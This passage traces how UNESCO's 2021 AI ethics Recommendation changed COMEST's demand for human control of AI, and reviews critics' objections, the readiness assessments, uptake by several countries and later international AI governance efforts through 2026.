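COMEST's demand for human control at all times changed more than most of its other principles. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), approved by states on 25 June, already contained the final wording.

| Text | General rule | Decisions with grave effects |
|---|---|---|
| Study, February 2019 | People keep control at all times | No separate principle |
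| First version, May 2020 | People may "share control" with AI, but they decide when to cede it and keep ultimate responsibility | No separate rule |
| First draft, September 2020 | People may have to "rely on" AI, but they decide when to cede control and keep ultimate responsibility and accountability | People make the final decision in matters of life and death |
| Negotiated text, June 2021 | People may "choose to rely on" AI; otherwise as in September | People also make the final decision where effects are irreversible or hard to reverse; as a rule, they should not cede life and death decisions to AI |
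| Adopted text, November 2021 | Same as June | Same as June |

The biggest change came in the first version of the Recommendation, where the experts replaced constant human control with a human decision about when to give up control. This permits the fast automated systems that a strict reading of COMEST's principle would have excluded, as long as people choose to use them and answer for the results.

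Later drafts restored some protection for decisions where mistakes matter most. The draft that governments considered in April 2021 mentioned only life and death decisions, and the negotiations that year extended the protection to irreversible ones. However, the words "as a rule" allow exceptions, which the text does not specify.

The final version also does little about people who approve a machine's proposal without really examining it, so Allegheny County could have satisfied it as easily as it could have satisfied COMEST's principle.

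### Ethics and human rights law

The fullest outside criticism in 2021 came from Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published on 30 April, GPD objected to the decision to start from ethics. It argued that human rights law already deals with most of the harms AI can cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that UN principles set out how that law applies to businesses. States also recognise human rights law far more widely than they would any new ethical framework. GPD warned that a separate ethical text would suggest that the law is inadequate, and that governments wanting to avoid their obligations could appeal to vaguer and weaker standards.

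The early drafts gave some grounds for this concern. In May 2020 the experts wrote that ethical values could guide policy where legal norms were unclear or did not yet exist. Some governments shared the concern and insisted in 2021 that human rights law come first. The final preamble is more cautious. It says that ethics can help develop "rights-based policy measures and legal norms" and requires ethical standards to respect international law fully.

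There is a reasonable case for keeping ethics in the text, because human rights law provides less guidance on questions such as AI's use of natural resources or whether a school should use AI at all. The danger GPD described arises when a government uses ethics to excuse a breach of rights, and the final text makes that excuse harder to defend.

GPD published a second assessment under the same title in August. It welcomed the stronger references to human rights and the passage on social scoring and mass surveillance, and accepted that the text now mostly treated ethics as a supplement to the law. It still objected that terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies were undefined, so states could interpret them as they liked.

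It also found the language on human oversight too weak. In April it had argued that a human should make the final decision whenever AI seriously affects someone's rights, as in criminal sentencing. In August it quoted the new sentence on life and death decisions and called for human oversight of any AI decision with legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. It did not discuss the extension to decisions that are hard to reverse, which would arguably cover a prison sentence. But many serious decisions, such as refusing a welfare payment, can be reversed. For these, the text requires an explanation and a chance of review, but it does not require a human to make the initial decision.

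GPD's April article had also criticised the draft for making about 100 policy recommendations without ranking them. Advice on impact assessments and human oversight appeared alongside suggestions that museums use AI and that artists be trained in it. COMEST had wanted a recommendation because it could contain specific proposals, but the draft gave a government with few staff little help in deciding which to carry out first. GPD added that several proposals, such as those on taxation, employment and healthcare, overlapped with the work of other international bodies, although the Executive Board had asked UNESCO to avoid such overlap.

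## What states and critics have made of it since 2021

Since 2021, UNESCO has tried to help governments decide where to start with the Recommendation's many proposals. The states that adopted it had asked for two tools, one for assessing countries and one for assessing individual AI systems. UNESCO launched both in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first global forum on the ethics of AI.

### How the two assessments work

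The first tool, UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), is a long questionnaire about a whole country. More than 20 outside experts helped the Secretariat write it. An assessment has four main steps.

1. An independent consultant or research organisation takes charge. A national team supports the work, with members from UNESCO, the government, universities, civil society and business.
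2. The assessors answer questions about the country's law, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technology. They can take many of the figures from public datasets.
3. They also examine how well existing policies work. If the country has an AI strategy, for example, they record whether it has a budget and whether anyone has evaluated it.
4. They write a country report, which UNESCO and the government use to plan reforms and training.

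Some questions address COMEST's concerns directly. The assessors must find out whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services, which would matter to the parents in Allegheny County. But the questionnaire has no heading for policing, intelligence or security, areas on which COMEST's group had wanted governments to report regularly. UNESCO also does not rank countries, so a poor result brings little outside pressure.

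The scale of each assessment depends on the money available. UNESCO worked with a private body, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, on the assessments of Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. But many members of the Executive Board had wanted UNESCO to fund its AI work from its regular budget.

The second tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), deals with a single AI system. The people responsible for it identify its benefits and risks, including its effects on human rights, workers, the environment and people in vulnerable situations. They then decide how to prevent or reduce harm, offer redress and monitor the system. Allegheny County officials would have had to consider how the risk score might affect poor families and what those families could do about a mistake.

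### From assessment to policy

Fifty countries were working with UNESCO on the readiness assessment in 2023 (ITEdgeNews, *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, 2023). The number had passed 70 by the Bangkok forum in 2025 (Media Rights Agenda, *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*). Kazakhstan launched its assessment in May 2026 (AI Spectrum India, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026). Both totals count participating countries, so they can include some that have only just begun.

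Chile is the best candidate for a policy that can be traced to an assessment. UNESCO spent a year on the assessment with the Chilean government and a consultancy, and recommended ways to update the national AI policy. In May 2024 the government published an updated policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The timing and subject fit, but Chile was apparently already planning the update, so the assessment may have shaped the new policy without prompting it.

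The link is weaker in El Salvador. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the country advanced its AI agenda after receiving its assessment. But the national AI agency had helped produce that assessment, so one of the main institutions involved already existed.

In India, UNESCO's partners consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. Consulting so widely should uncover problems that officials overlook, but one of the partners, the IndiaAI Mission, was a government programme with an obvious interest in a favourable report.

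Taking part in the assessment has not quickly led to an AI strategy in every country. ITEdgeNews names Botswana, Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Gabon and Malawi among the countries engaged in the assessment in 2023, but none of the five is among the 13 African countries that Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, list as having an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Kenya is on both lists. An assessment can take more than a year and may lead to something other than a strategy.

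Adopting a policy may not change what governments do either. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarises a global index of responsible AI (GIRAI), which covers national frameworks in general. The index's researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. Meanwhile, the average number of responsible AI topics in Global South countries' frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7. UNESCO's work may have contributed to that growth, but so may regional strategies and the example of European law, and the index does not separate these influences.

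Companies show a similar gap. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured, comprehensive training. UNESCO also found that companies were sidelining human rights and environmental effects when managing AI risks. COMEST had asked companies to consider both under its principle of responsibility.

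### The first round of state reports

COMEST's group had used reporting by states to distinguish a recommendation from a declaration. UNESCO told the drafters in 2020 that states would generally report every four years, which put the first round of reports on AI in 2025. It is unclear how many states reported or what they disclosed.

The response to UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, which the General Conference adopted at the same session in 2021, gives an idea of how many states might have reported on AI. The first consolidated report on open science used information from 77 countries, according to Current Awareness Portal's *ユネスコ、「オープンサイエンスに関する勧告」を受けた、加盟国の取組状況をまとめた初の統合報告書を公開*, a notice from a Japanese library news service. That is about 40% of UNESCO's members. If a similar share responded on AI, most states did not report, although UNESCO's constitution requires all of them to.

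The readiness assessment has become the more visible form of follow-up. It suits the Executive Board members who in 2019 wanted to build skills and share good practice. It is less useful for the monitoring that COMEST's group had in mind, because a government can decline to take part.

### Whether the Recommendation became a reference

COMEST's group doubted that a declaration would quickly become an international reference, and expected a recommendation to do better. The table compares the 2021 text with the main alternatives. Most of the details come from Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*

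| Instrument | Participation | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019, since revised | 38 members and eight other countries | Non-binding political commitment |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Adopted for all 193 member states of the time | Non-binding; states apply it voluntarily |
| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | 18 countries and the European Union had signed, but none had ratified by March 2026 | Binding on those that ratify, once in force |
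| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The Dialogue is open to all UN members | Scientific advice and discussion, with no binding rules |

UNESCO's text has the widest formal support of the three sets of norms, but the OECD principles came earlier and had the backing of the G20.

Golpayegani and colleagues examined 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, including UNESCO's. They ran software on all 13 to find recurring topics and combined the results into 157 concepts and ten broad themes about what counts as success in AI. They concluded that international bodies need to move beyond high-level principles and coordinate their approaches better.

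COMEST's group had said much the same about the principles of 2018, which suggests that the Recommendation did not solve the problem. But the study looked only at what the documents contain, so it cannot show which of them governments use. Eight of the 13 documents also came from the European Union, so European priorities weigh heavily in the results.

Okolo and Raji argue that the OECD principles, the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks are gaining momentum without most countries of the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. This supports UNESCO's claim that its membership gives it a role that the OECD cannot fill. Yet their review of national and regional policies in those parts of the world sets out to compare them with the AI Act and the OECD principles. UNESCO's text would have been the natural choice if it were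 the usual reference for developing countries.

The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 comes closest to what COMEST's group had hoped for in Africa. According to Okolo and Raji, dozens of African experts contributed to it. It covers development, skills and infrastructure, and draws on African values such as Ubuntu. The group called for strategies of this kind in 2019, but participants at the Benguérir forum had done so two months earlier, and the African Union had its own reasons to write one.

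The European Union has gone furthest towards enforceable rules. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, applies directly to companies and prohibits social scoring, which UNESCO's Recommendation also rejects. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, seven months before the General Conference adopted the Recommendation, so the ban cannot have come from the adopted text.

Most commentary since 2021 concerns the Recommendation, not COMEST's study, so COMEST's reasons for preferring a recommendation to a declaration have received much less scrutiny than the text that resulted. Golpayegani and colleagues, for example, analysed the 2021 text but left out the study, which is reasonable because they were comparing formal policies and the study was only expert advice.

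### The United Nations starts its own process

Governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for globally harmonised rules, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI is Developing Faster than Rules Can Keep Up* (2026). Days earlier, a UN panel had proposed a shared framework for responsible AI, as Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports. There would be little reason for either proposal if governments already treated the Recommendation as the common framework.

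UNESCO still has some influence over the process. The heads of the Dialogue's joint secretariat included UNESCO's Director-General, the head of the ITU and the UN's envoy for digital technologies, according to *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening session.

The UN's scientific panel has also examined how well AI works in different languages, a subject that COMEST's group had stressed. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from November 2026, summarises the panel's evidence that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages and that its safety protections are easier to get around in some languages with little available data. COMEST's group had asked for support for many languages mainly to protect cultural diversity, and the panel's findings add safety as a reason.

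Duplication has proved hard to avoid, as the Executive Board feared in 2019. The UN Development Programme runs its own national AI assessments and had completed 26 by July 2026, with ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). A small ministry could now be answering similar questions from two UN bodies.

### The United States and the limits of universality

The United States and Israel were outside UNESCO when it adopted the Recommendation in 2021. UNESCO often presents the Recommendation as a text that 193 countries adopted. Golpayegani and colleagues go further and wrongly call it the only international AI document with a consensus among all recognised countries.

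The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again, and its reasons were again unrelated to AI. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after a state gives notice, so the country remains a member until 31 December 2026. After that it will have no duty to report on the Recommendation.

This gap is serious but partial. Okolo and Raji report that the United States has almost half the world's data centres and many of the companies that set standards in practice. China, the other leading AI power, remains a member of UNESCO. The gap also matters less than it would for a treaty, because the Recommendation would not have bound the United States anyway.

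### What the Riyadh forum agreed

More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended UNESCO's fourth global forum, held in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. After a closed ministerial meeting on 15 September, the three organisers, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE (a research centre on AI ethics), issued a joint statement. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026), they called for closer international cooperation. The statement does not in itself commit the other governments whose ministers were present.

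Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy head, said at the opening of the Riyadh forum that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace," according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi data and AI authority, said the country's 2022 AI ethics principles were in line with UNESCO's text. He also mentioned a new national framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026). These are examples of a government adopting policies that match the Recommendation, but they do not show how Saudi officials use AI, which UNESCO has no power to inspect.

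Hosting such an event also brings prestige. ICAIRE presented the forum as confirmation of Riyadh's standing in AI governance, as in the headline of Hassan (2026), *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*. That prestige may encourage a government to do more, but it can also reward one that has done little beyond publishing principles.

### The dispute over non-binding norms

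UNESCO's current Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, argues in Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia* that countries are increasingly turning the Recommendation's principles into policies, strategies and institutions. Chile gives this some support. Supporters can also point out that UNESCO's members went from a first vote to an adopted text in two years, while no signatory had ratified the Council of Europe's convention 18 months after it opened for signature. A government that would refuse a treaty may still accept advice and help with its laws.

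Critics reply that voluntary norms change little when a government or company has a strong reason to ignore them. Golpayegani and colleagues write that the lack of legal obligation has limited the practical effect of such texts. They also note that UNESCO addresses governments, although it offers guidance to companies too. Under the AI Act, by contrast, people can rely on the rules in national courts. COMEST's group wanted to help states deal with powerful multinational companies, but a recommendation is weakest here because a government must pass a law before it can compel a company to do anything.

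The supporters are probably right that UNESCO could not have secured a binding text from so many states by 2021. But wide agreement and visits from assessors are poor evidence of better conduct. To test whether conduct has improved, researchers would need to follow particular laws and AI systems before and after an assessment, and compare them with those in similar countries that were not assessed.

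### Calls for human control in 2026

At the Riyadh forum, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, spoke of growing concern about AI safety and oversight of AI's increasing capabilities, according to Xinhua. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account of talks between Presidents Xi and Trump that month said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

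The wording is close to COMEST's principle that people should keep control of AI at all times. It is stricter than the 2021 Recommendation, which lets people give up control in some circumstances. But Burnham worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, a danger that COMEST's group did not discuss. The group was more concerned with decisions such as whether to investigate a family.

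The resemblance does not show that the study influenced either government. Human control was a common demand before 2019 and appears in the Asilomar principles, which COMEST's group cited. Recent advances in AI also gave both governments a more immediate reason to raise the issue.
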